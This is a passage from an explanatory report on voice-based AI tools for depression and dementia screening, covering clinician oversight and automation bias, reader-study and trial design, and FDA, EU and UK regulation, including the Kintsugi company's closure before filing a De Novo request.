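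The tasks also differ, because every hard case in Microsoft's comparison had a diagnosis to find, while most people in a screening program are healthy. The physicians worked alone, although hospitals would normally refer such cases to specialists or teams. The comparison was also a simulation, and EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that it did not establish patient outcomes. MAI-DxO's accuracy is not evidence of how well a different tool would perform, in this case a voice tool that agrees with a questionnaire for fewer than three in four people.

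The objection does apply to narrower tasks, such as measuring speaking rate. Software that has passed analytical validation probably does this better than a doctor can by ear. If it finds that a patient's speech has slowed, the doctor should not overrule it because the patient sounded faster to her, but she should decide what the slowing means.

Giving the doctor and the tool separate parts of the task may work better than asking the doctor to agree or disagree with a finished diagnosis. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided the work this way in advance, and their average effect was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to rely on. For depression, a practice could decide beforehand that every patient the tool flags will complete a PHQ-9, whatever the doctor thinks of the score. The tool would then determine who gets the questionnaire, and the doctor would interpret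 the answers.

### Designing a reader study

In a reader study, clinicians judge a fixed set of cases whose diagnoses the researchers know. Before starting one, the developers should watch a few typical users work with the tool's display. A doctor might read a score of 0.62 as a 62% risk, or take "no result" to mean "healthy". Such mistakes call for a clearer display, but an accuracy study would not reveal why the doctor made them.

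A study of clinician oversight has to compare clinicians alone, the tool alone, and clinicians with the tool on the same cases. Without the tool-alone result, it can't show whether the clinicians added anything. The cases should include video or audio of the consultation, because clinicians can hear some of what the tool measures, and a written summary would remove that overlap.

The test cases must also include some that the tool gets wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it showed participants only correct advice, so its gain in accuracy doesn't measure what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses alone and then with the AI's suggestion. In ten cases, they next saw deliberately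 faulty explanations without being told they were faulty.

For speech, the planned errors should be ones the tool could really make:

- a false flag caused by room noise or an accent
- a missed case in someone who speaks fluently
- a transcript that assigns the nurse's words to the patient
- a confident score for a patient whose illness the validation studies excluded

Missed cases need special attention. Of the 263 errors that Kintsugi's tool would make in 1,000 patients, only 29 would be missed cases, so a random sample of 40 patients would contain about one of them.

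Each clinician first records a diagnosis and a probability, then sees the tool's output and may change both. Suppose 20 clinicians judge 40 cases each, and the tool is wrong in 12 of the 40:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Correct before seeing the tool | 420 | 168 | 588 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 84 | 5 | 89 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 14 | 72 | 86 |
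| Correct afterward | 490 | 101 | 591 |

The tool raised clinicians' accuracy from 75% to 88% when its output was correct and lowered it from 70% to 42% when its output was wrong. These effects nearly cancel, so overall accuracy changes only from 73.5% to 73.9%, and reporting that figure alone would hide them. Clinicians ultimately overrode 12.5% of correct outputs and 42% of wrong ones. Good oversight would widen that gap. If the tool's error rate is higher in the study than it would be in the clinic, the researchers must also reweight the results to the expected rate.

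Having clinicians write down a diagnosis before they see the output shows how the output changes their decisions, but it may also make them rely on their own judgment more than they would in a busy practice. A second, randomly chosen group should see the output from the start. Researchers should time both groups and include the minutes spent making and repeating speech recordings. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians took 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

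The initial probabilities also allow a test for double counting. The researchers can fit

log-odds(condition) = a + b × log-odds(clinician's first estimate) + c × flag

where the flag is 1 or 0. The quantity e^c is the factor by which a flag, compared with no flag, should multiply the odds once the clinician's own estimate is taken into account. With Kintsugi's published accuracy, it would be about 7 if the tool's information were entirely new to her, and 1 if she had already used all of it. If clinicians change their estimates by more than e^c justifies, they are giving the tool too much weight.

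If the product includes explanations, some clinicians in the test should work without them. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* also suggests comparing the features that contributed most to correct and incorrect outputs. If the same features dominate both, seeing them will not help a clinician spot the errors.

The precision of a reader study's estimate of how often clinicians catch errors depends on how many decisions they make on wrong outputs. If clinicians catch 40% of errors, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 independent decisions. But decisions by the same clinician are correlated. If each clinician judges 12 wrong outputs and the correlation is 0.1, the study needs about 194 decisions on wrong outputs, which requires 17 clinicians. It needs more if nearly everyone misses the error in some cases.

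### From live use to patient outcomes

Clinicians in a reader study know that their decisions can't harm anyone, and they have no patients waiting. The next step is a small live evaluation in a few practices, after a silent run has shown that the tool works with the practices' equipment. Researchers log failed recordings, time spent, and overrides and the reasons clinicians give for them. They also check how many flagged patients get the follow-up.

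They also need reference assessments for a sample of the overridden flags, because the override rate doesn't show whether the dismissed flags were correct. In the practice with 170 flags, 80 of them correct, doctors who dismissed 40% of the flags at random would miss 32 true cases, and sensitivity would fall from 80% to 48%. If they dismissed the same number but chose only false alarms, they would miss none of those cases.

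A live evaluation of this size can find faults in how people use the tool, but showing whether patients benefit requires a randomized trial. Randomizing practices is better than randomizing individual patients, because using the tool may make a doctor more alert to depression and change how she treats all her patients. The people who measure symptoms at the end should not know which practices used the tool.

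Such a trial has to be large because the tool changes care for only some patients. If doctors already recognize 50 of every 100 people with depression, a voice tool would find about 24 of the other 50, by the earlier estimate. If treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, about five more of the 100 recover. Detecting a rise in recovery from 50% to 55% with 80% power takes about 1,560 people with depression in each arm. At 10% prevalence, that means 15,600 patients per arm, before allowing for similarities among patients in the same practice. If doctors ignore half of the correct flags, the benefit halves and the trial needs about four times as many people.

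Researchers can also use a long trial to test whether doctors lose skill. The typical experiment in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis lasted a single session, which is too short to show whether doctors listen less carefully or ask fewer questions after a year with a tool. Researchers could give doctors in every arm a set of cases to judge unaided at the start and a comparable set at the end. If scores fall only among doctors who used the tool, those doctors have become worse at the judgment they need to oversee it and to diagnose patients when it is unavailable.

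## What regulators and reporting standards require

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, partly because a clinician can check its advice. The exemption also depends on the kind of data the software analyzes, so a speech tool doesn't qualify even if a doctor reviews every flag.

### Why the US exemption excludes speech classifiers

Congress created the exemption in 2016. The FDA revised its interpretation of it on January 6, 2026, replacing guidance from 2022, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The agency reissued the document with a minor correction on January 29. To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The table applies them to the tool that flagged the 74-year-old woman.

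| Criterion | The woman's tool |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a "signal acquisition system" | Fails, because it analyzes recorded sound |
| It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as symptoms and test results | Fails, because its input is a recording |
| It supports a health professional's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Probably fails, because it flags possible impairment |
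| The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation | Depends on the features and what the screen shows |

The FDA uses "signal acquisition system" to mean equipment that measures something about the body for a medical purpose. A tablet's microphone counts as one when software uses the recording to look for disease. One of the FDA's examples is software that analyzes the sound of people coughing or reciting certain sentences to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection. The agency considers this software a device because it fails the first three criteria. A tool that analyzes a person's spoken description of a picture for signs of dementia fails the first criterion because it also uses a signal from such a system.

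Changing a message from "depressed" to "possible signs of depression, consider further evaluation" would probably not satisfy the third criterion, and it would have no effect on the first. In another FDA example, software examines five consecutive intervals between heartbeats, identifies a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up testing. The FDA still counts this as a specific diagnostic output or directive.

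Software can fully meet the fourth criterion and still be a device, but the criterion is a useful guide to what clinicians need. The FDA recommends telling clinicians who the software is for, which inputs it needs and of what quality, how the developers built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data are missing or corrupted. The agency wants clinicians to be able to check the software's advice partly because of automation bias, which experiments have shown in several medical tasks.

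Software that transcribes a recording itself would still fail the first criterion, even if it analyzed only the patient's words. A separate program might qualify if it combined a pause measurement from an authorized device with the patient's symptoms, since the FDA generally treats results from legally marketed devices as medical information. But someone would first have to get the pause measurement authorized. The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

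### De Novo review and the wellness boundary

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of most class II (moderate-risk) devices use the 510(k) route, in which they show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can submit a De Novo request with evidence that the device's benefits outweigh its risks.

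If the FDA grants the De Novo request, it creates a new device type and usually sets "special controls", which are requirements for every device of that type. Later manufacturers can then use the 510(k) route. The first company therefore pays for much of the work of establishing what evidence is adequate, and its competitors benefit. Few AI devices go through De Novo. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts two among the 86 AI devices the FDA authorized in the second quarter of 2026.

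Some companies avoid review by selling a wellness product. The FDA does not regulate low-risk products that only promote general wellness, and it kept this policy when it replaced its 2019 guidance in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. An app that tells users they spoke more slowly than usual and suggests a break could count as a wellness product, but telling them that their speech shows signs of depression is a claim about a disease. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that labeling, claims or functions that refer to disease or suggest clinical decision-making can bring even a low-risk product under FDA oversight.

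At the FDA committee's November 2025 meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that wellness and mental health products overlap because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) also records the opposing view from Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot. He argued that existing rules already address the main risks of such products. A wellness label gives a clinic no evidence that a voice score is accurate.

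### A precedent: the autism diagnosis aid

The closest well-documented precedent for a speech classifier is the Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid, later sold as Canvas Dx, which the FDA authorized through its De Novo pathway in June 2021. It helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to 5 years who are at risk of developmental delay. The software combines a parent's questionnaire, a doctor's questionnaire, and answers from trained analysts who watch short home videos of the child, but it does not analyze the child's voice.

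The main study compared its results with specialist diagnoses for 425 children at 14 sites. Specialists diagnosed autism in 122 of them. The FDA's published percentages and error counts imply the following results:

| | Autism | No autism |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 |
| No answer | 58 | 232 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 |

The aid gave no answer for 290 children, or 68%. Among the other 135, sensitivity was 98.4% and specificity was 78.9%. If every missing answer counted as an error, sensitivity would be 52% and specificity 18%.

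Those last two figures make the aid look worse than it is. A positive result was about ten times as common in children with autism as in those without, so it multiplies the odds of autism by about 10. A negative result divides the odds by more than 20. Both are strong evidence by the usual standards. If a voice tool had 75% sensitivity and specificity among the patients who get an answer, a positive result would only triple the odds, and a negative result would only divide them by 3. The autism aid therefore shows that the FDA can accept a device that often gives no answer, but it doesn't show that the FDA will accept a device that answers more often with weaker evidence.

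The special controls for this type of device cover much of the evidence that a speech tool would need:

- clinical testing against a reference diagnosis, with sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values
- software verification and validation, a hazard analysis, a technical description of the algorithm and a cybersecurity assessment
- testing that shows the intended users can operate the device safely and correctly
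- labeling that explains each output, how the developers chose the cutoffs and what the clinical study found, and that warns against using the device as a stand-alone diagnostic

These controls apply to autism aids. EarliPoint, an aid that tracks children's eye movements, later reached the market through the 510(k) route by comparison with Cognoa's device. A speech tool for depression would probably get its own controls, and a requirement for recording quality would be an obvious addition.

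### Kintsugi's four years with the FDA

Kintsugi wanted to set the same kind of precedent for voice. In a copy of the registry entry for its main study, the company describes the device's intended use as screening people aged 22 and over for vocal signs of a current moderate or severe depressive episode. Only care providers licensed to screen for depression would use the device, and it would not replace a full evaluation.

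The company had one-hour meetings with the FDA in four successive years. Companies use these pre-submission meetings to get advice before they apply, and the advice does not commit the agency to a decision. Kintsugi gave the topics in its slides for the committee:

| Year | Topics |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Suitability for De Novo; the reference diagnosis |
| 2023 | The wording of the intended use; the reference diagnosis again; pilot results; design of the main trial |
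| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity; the statistical analysis plan; settling disagreements between assessors |
| 2025 | Clinical utility; design of the precision and human-factors studies |

Kintsugi describes each meeting as reaching "alignment" but doesn't give the FDA's answers, so it is unclear whether the agency accepted the 75% minimum that Chang defended by citing low agreement between SCID-5 interviews. The reference diagnosis took up part of the first two meetings, and in 2025 the company was still discussing how to study precision, clinical utility and use by clinicians.

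After the 132-person pilot, a second pilot for up to 500 people began in March 2024, according to Kintsugi's registry entry. The main study, for up to 1,000 English-speaking adults in the United States, started on March 27, 2025, and Kintsugi registered November 2025 as its planned completion date. No results have appeared in the public record. The company's slides also called the technology "language-agnostic", a claim that a study of English speakers could not support.

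On February 11, 2026, the company announced that it was closing its commercial operations, AI Directory reports. It released its models and research openly.

#### Did the FDA refuse the application?

Accounts of the closure differ on the status of Kintsugi's FDA application. Chang wrote in her closing letter that the company had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which readers could take to mean it had received clearance. Nico, in *4 Years in Limbo*, a startup newsletter, describes nearly four years of waiting for clearance, as if an application had been pending throughout. Kintsugi's slides referred to a main study "in its FDA De Novo submission".

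The FDA's official summary of the November 2025 meeting is the best evidence on whether Kintsugi filed its De Novo submission, and it calls the submission "upcoming". *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy that presented at the meeting, states that Kintsugi never filed. Hart's Verge article, *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (2026), is consistent with this and reports that the money ran out while the company was waiting for its final submission.

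Kintsugi therefore almost certainly closed without filing a De Novo request, so the FDA did not refuse one. The dates support this too, because the company closed 97 days after the meeting and the FDA's target for a De Novo decision is 150 review days. The FDA does not publish pending or declined requests, so no official document confirms that Kintsugi filed none in that time.

#### Slow regulation or unfinished evidence?

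Chang blames the process. She told Hart that the company spent much of its time teaching the regulator about AI, and federal government shutdowns caused further delay. Innolitics says the company spent $16 million on regulatory work. Nico says it spent more than that and would have needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. Innolitics argues that the FDA asks for too much evidence before release because it doubts that companies will collect any afterward. It also points to the patients who go undetected while a useful tool waits, a harm that regulators rarely see. Innolitics has an interest in the subject because it sells regulatory advice, but it is right that delay harms these patients.

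The timing and the published results suggest that the evidence was unfinished. A De Novo request required the main study, which was due to end only about ten weeks before the company closed. The published evaluation compared the tool only with the PHQ-9 and excluded indeterminate results from its accuracy figures.

The main study might also have produced disappointing results. Suppose half of its 1,000 participants were depressed and the tool gave no result for 35% of them, leaving 325 depressed people with results. If the FDA required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to reach 75%, the tool would have needed a true sensitivity of about 82% to have an 80% chance of meeting that requirement. With a true sensitivity of 75%, the lower end would typically have been about 70%.

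The record more strongly supports the explanation that Kintsugi's evidence was unfinished, because a faster review could not have helped a company that had not yet filed. Earlier or more frequent advice might have brought the main study forward, and one hour a year was little time for a new kind of device. But the public documents do not show how long the FDA took to answer each request or how much time Kintsugi needed for its own studies. The closure is also not evidence of whether the tool was accurate, since the FDA never had a complete application to judge.

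Authorization might not have saved the company. Innolitics gives the example of Pear Therapeutics, which went bankrupt in 2023 despite having three FDA-authorized digital treatments. It had reported revenue of $12.7 million against expenses of $136 million. Insurers wanted evidence from ordinary care, and companies that had spent their money on authorization could not afford to collect it.

Anyone can now download Kintsugi's model, but a company that wants to sell a product built on it still has to produce its own evidence. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed record of training, validation and safety testing that regulators expect. A copy of the model's documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists "clinical decision support" among the intended uses and warns against diagnosis without clinical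 oversight. Under the FDA's first criterion, a commercial product that used the model to screen patients would be a device whether or not clinicians oversaw its use.

### How to check a company's regulatory claims

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026). Moen, who writes for the maker of a mental health app, found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them. The list could still include speech classifiers, since most are not generative. It gives each device's name, maker and product code, but not whether the device analyzes speech. To find out, a buyer would have to ask the company for the device's authorization number and read the intended use in the FDA's summary.

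Kintsugi chose the De Novo route, which implies that it knew of no authorized device similar enough to serve as a comparison. At the November 2025 meeting, the FDA gave diagnostic aids for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as its examples of authorized mental health diagnostics.

Several official-sounding phrases mean less than authorization:

- **Breakthrough designation.** Noah Labs (2026) announced this status for a voice tool for heart failure. The designation speeds up the FDA's review without lowering the standard of evidence. Medical Device Network reported that US approval was still pending and that certification in the European Union was under way.
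- **Registration.** Aural Analytics announced that the FDA had registered its speech product as a class II "computerized cognitive assessment aid". Most devices of this type are exempt from review before sale, and registration does not mean that the FDA has examined the evidence. The type covers aids that assess a person's level of cognitive function, not tools that diagnose a disease.
- **Privacy and security certificates.** Canary Speech (2026) describes its product in an industry registry as clinical decision support to screen for major depression and generalized anxiety. Under "Regulatory Approval", its entry gives compliance with the US health privacy law and certificates for information security and AI management. None of these is a device authorization or evidence of diagnostic accuracy.

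### Device classes and human oversight in the European Union

The European Union regulates medical software mainly by its purpose and the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher:

| Worst likely result of a decision based on the software | Class |
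|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

An independent organization called a notified body has to assess the manufacturer's quality system and technical evidence for devices in class IIa and above. A tool that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer to a memory clinic would probably be class IIa. A depression tool could be class IIb, because a false "no signs" result might leave a patient with severe depression untreated.

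The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

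In the United States, one condition for exempting software from device law is that clinicians can review its reasoning. In Europe, human oversight is an extra requirement for a product that is already regulated. An override button would be weak evidence of compliance, since a doctor who cannot tell when the tool is wrong will not know when to press it. A reader study is the natural way to show that oversight works, although Article 14 does not require one.

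The AI Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028. Developers have to confirm which date is in force before they plan a launch. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

### Britain's 2026 guidance on voice technology

Many British doctors already use ambient scribes, which record consultations and write notes. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 29, 2026), the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained that whether such software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, as the manufacturer presents it in the labeling, instructions and promotional material.

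| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Writes a transcript or summary for the clinician to review | No |
| Writes the same summary, but the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Adds optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses | Yes |
| Orders follow-up tests without a clinician's confirmation | Yes |

The first two products can be the same software. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product from the rules if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, for instance in a sales presentation. The MHRA considers warnings the weakest way to reduce risk and expects manufacturers to change the design first.

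If a product is a device, the next step is to find its class. The British rules come from an older European directive, under which much software is class I and needs no outside certification. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is class IIa, which requires outside certification. The MHRA counts software as allowing direct diagnosis if it gives "decisive information" for a diagnosis, such as the probability of a disease calculated from a consultation, and clinicians will rely on that information to decide treatment or management. A score for possible depression or cognitive impairment fits that description closely. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation instead.

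The Royal College of Physicians objects that this approach could lead to different rules for similar technologies, depending on how companies market them, and that the distinction is not straightforward in practice. A summary that leaves out a patient's hesitant answer about suicidal thoughts could affect care even if the software's maker claims only that it saves typing. The objection is weaker for a speech biomarker, because a disease score has little purpose except to inform a medical decision. The greater risk is that an update adds such a score to a scribe already in wide use.

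The MHRA expects manufacturers to reconsider whether the medical device rules apply every time they change a product. A company that adds a "possible low mood" label to its AI scribe may turn administrative software into a class IIa device. It would then need certification before supplying the new feature, even if the recording and transcription software had not changed.

### Updating the software after release

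Software changes more often than most medical equipment. Hart reports the complaint that FDA rules can force a company to freeze a model that it would otherwise keep improving. The agency's answer is the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and, once the FDA has authorized it, can make the listed changes without a new submission. The plan has three parts:

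1. a description of the planned changes
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact

Changes made under a plan have to keep the device within its intended use. A plan could cover a new version of the speech recognizer, but probably not an extension from depression to dementia. Innolitics found references to such plans in 12 of the 86 authorizations in the second quarter of 2026. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, a provider can later make a change it described in the original assessment without that change counting as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

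Replacing the recognizer shows how precise the pass marks need to be. Suppose the developers of the woman's tool keep recordings from the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, 100 of whom have the condition. They run the recordings through the tool with the old recognizer and again with the new one, using the same classifier and threshold.

| | Old recognizer | New recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 80 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
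| False alarms | 90 of 900 | 126 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 40% |

A plan that only required sensitivity not to fall would allow this update, even though the update adds nine false alarms for each extra case it detects. The plan should therefore set limits for both sensitivity and specificity, overall and for the main accents. It should also limit how many patients can gain or lose a flag. In this example, if the new version flags 6 cases that the old one missed but misses 2 that the old one caught, the net gain is 4 cases, but 8 results have changed.

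The developers can use the plan only if they know about the change. Many speech tools send audio over the internet to another company's recognizer, which the supplier may update without notice. The plan does not authorize such unplanned changes. The developers need a contract that fixes the recognizer's version or gives advance warning of updates. They should also run a standard set of recordings through the live system every day and compare the transcripts with earlier ones.

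### Monitoring after release

Manufacturers have to investigate serious incidents and report them to regulators. These reports include few of the cases that a screening tool misses, because doctors rarely learn of them, so developers have to look for missed cases themselves.

The flag rate is the easiest measure to monitor. The old version of the woman's tool flags 17% of patients and the new one 21%. In a practice that tests 200 people a month, that means 42 flags instead of 34, which is within the old version's normal range of about 24 to 44. Across many practices that together test 5,000 people a month, the expected number rises from 850 to 1,050, well outside the range of 798 to 902 that chance would usually produce with the old version. If the practices share their counts, the manufacturer can detect within a month a fault that no single practice would notice. The manufacturer should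 also track failed recordings and missing answers for each phone model and software version.

Checking that the tool flags the right people still requires reference diagnoses, which cost much more, for a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients. If half of one month's 5,000 patients complete a questionnaire for other reasons, they are convenient to use but aren't a random sample, because doctors probably give the questionnaire to those who seem unwell.

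Speakers at the FDA committee's meeting disagreed about how much evidence can wait until after release. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted the FDA to examine possible drift (a gradual change in performance) before authorizing a product. Diana Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could evaluate systems that change constantly. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT asked for interfaces that would let independent researchers test a product at any time. They were discussing generative AI, but such an interface would also suit speech tools, because an outside laboratory could submit the same recordings after each update.

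Innolitics proposes collecting most of the evidence after release, in "something closer to a 90/10 split". It argues that data from ordinary care are cheaper and can reveal both overfitting and drift, which a single study before release may miss. This is a good argument for continued monitoring but a weaker one for a small study beforehand, since Innolitics also acknowledges that companies have historically lost the incentive to collect evidence once they could sell. A speech tool's first months of sales would in effect become its external validation, and real patients would receive the wrong flags. The proposal would be safer if the authorization ended automatically when the company missed a deadline for results.

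### What the reporting standards cover

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a tool. Researchers have separate standards for publishing and judging the studies behind it, and four of these cover AI:

| Standard | Use | What it would reveal about a speech study |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting studies that develop or test a prediction model | Where the speakers came from, how the team chose the features, and whether it checked calibration |
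| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting studies of an AI test's diagnostic accuracy | The reference diagnosis, the cutoff, and what happened to indeterminate results |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging the quality, risk of bias and applicability of prediction-model studies | Whether leakage or an unsuitable comparison group makes the results untrustworthy |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting early, small-scale use of AI decision support with real patients | How clinicians used the tool, what went wrong, and whether the software changed during the study |

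A project may need all four at different times. A team would follow TRIPOD+AI when it publishes its classifier, STARD-AI when it compares the finished tool with specialist diagnoses, and DECIDE-AI when it first tries the tool in a few practices. PROBAST+AI is mainly for readers, such as systematic reviewers or a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool. It has separate questions for a model's development and its evaluation, because a badly developed model can still be evaluated properly.

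TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and DECIDE-AI are checklists for describing a study, and following them does not make the tool accurate. Mazur and colleagues disclosed that 31% of eligible participants in the Kintsugi study had invalid audio files. This is good reporting because it lets a clinic ask how many of its own recordings would fail, but it does not make the recordings usable. They left out detail about how they set the thresholds, which makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret but does not prove them wrong.

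A favorable PROBAST+AI rating means readers can trust a study's performance estimate, whether it is high or low, so a well-designed study could get the best rating and report an AUC of 0.56. General checklists can also miss problems specific to speech. None of the four has an item specifically about testing a model on the silent parts of recordings, so a team could complete every item without discovering that its classifier relies on room acoustics.
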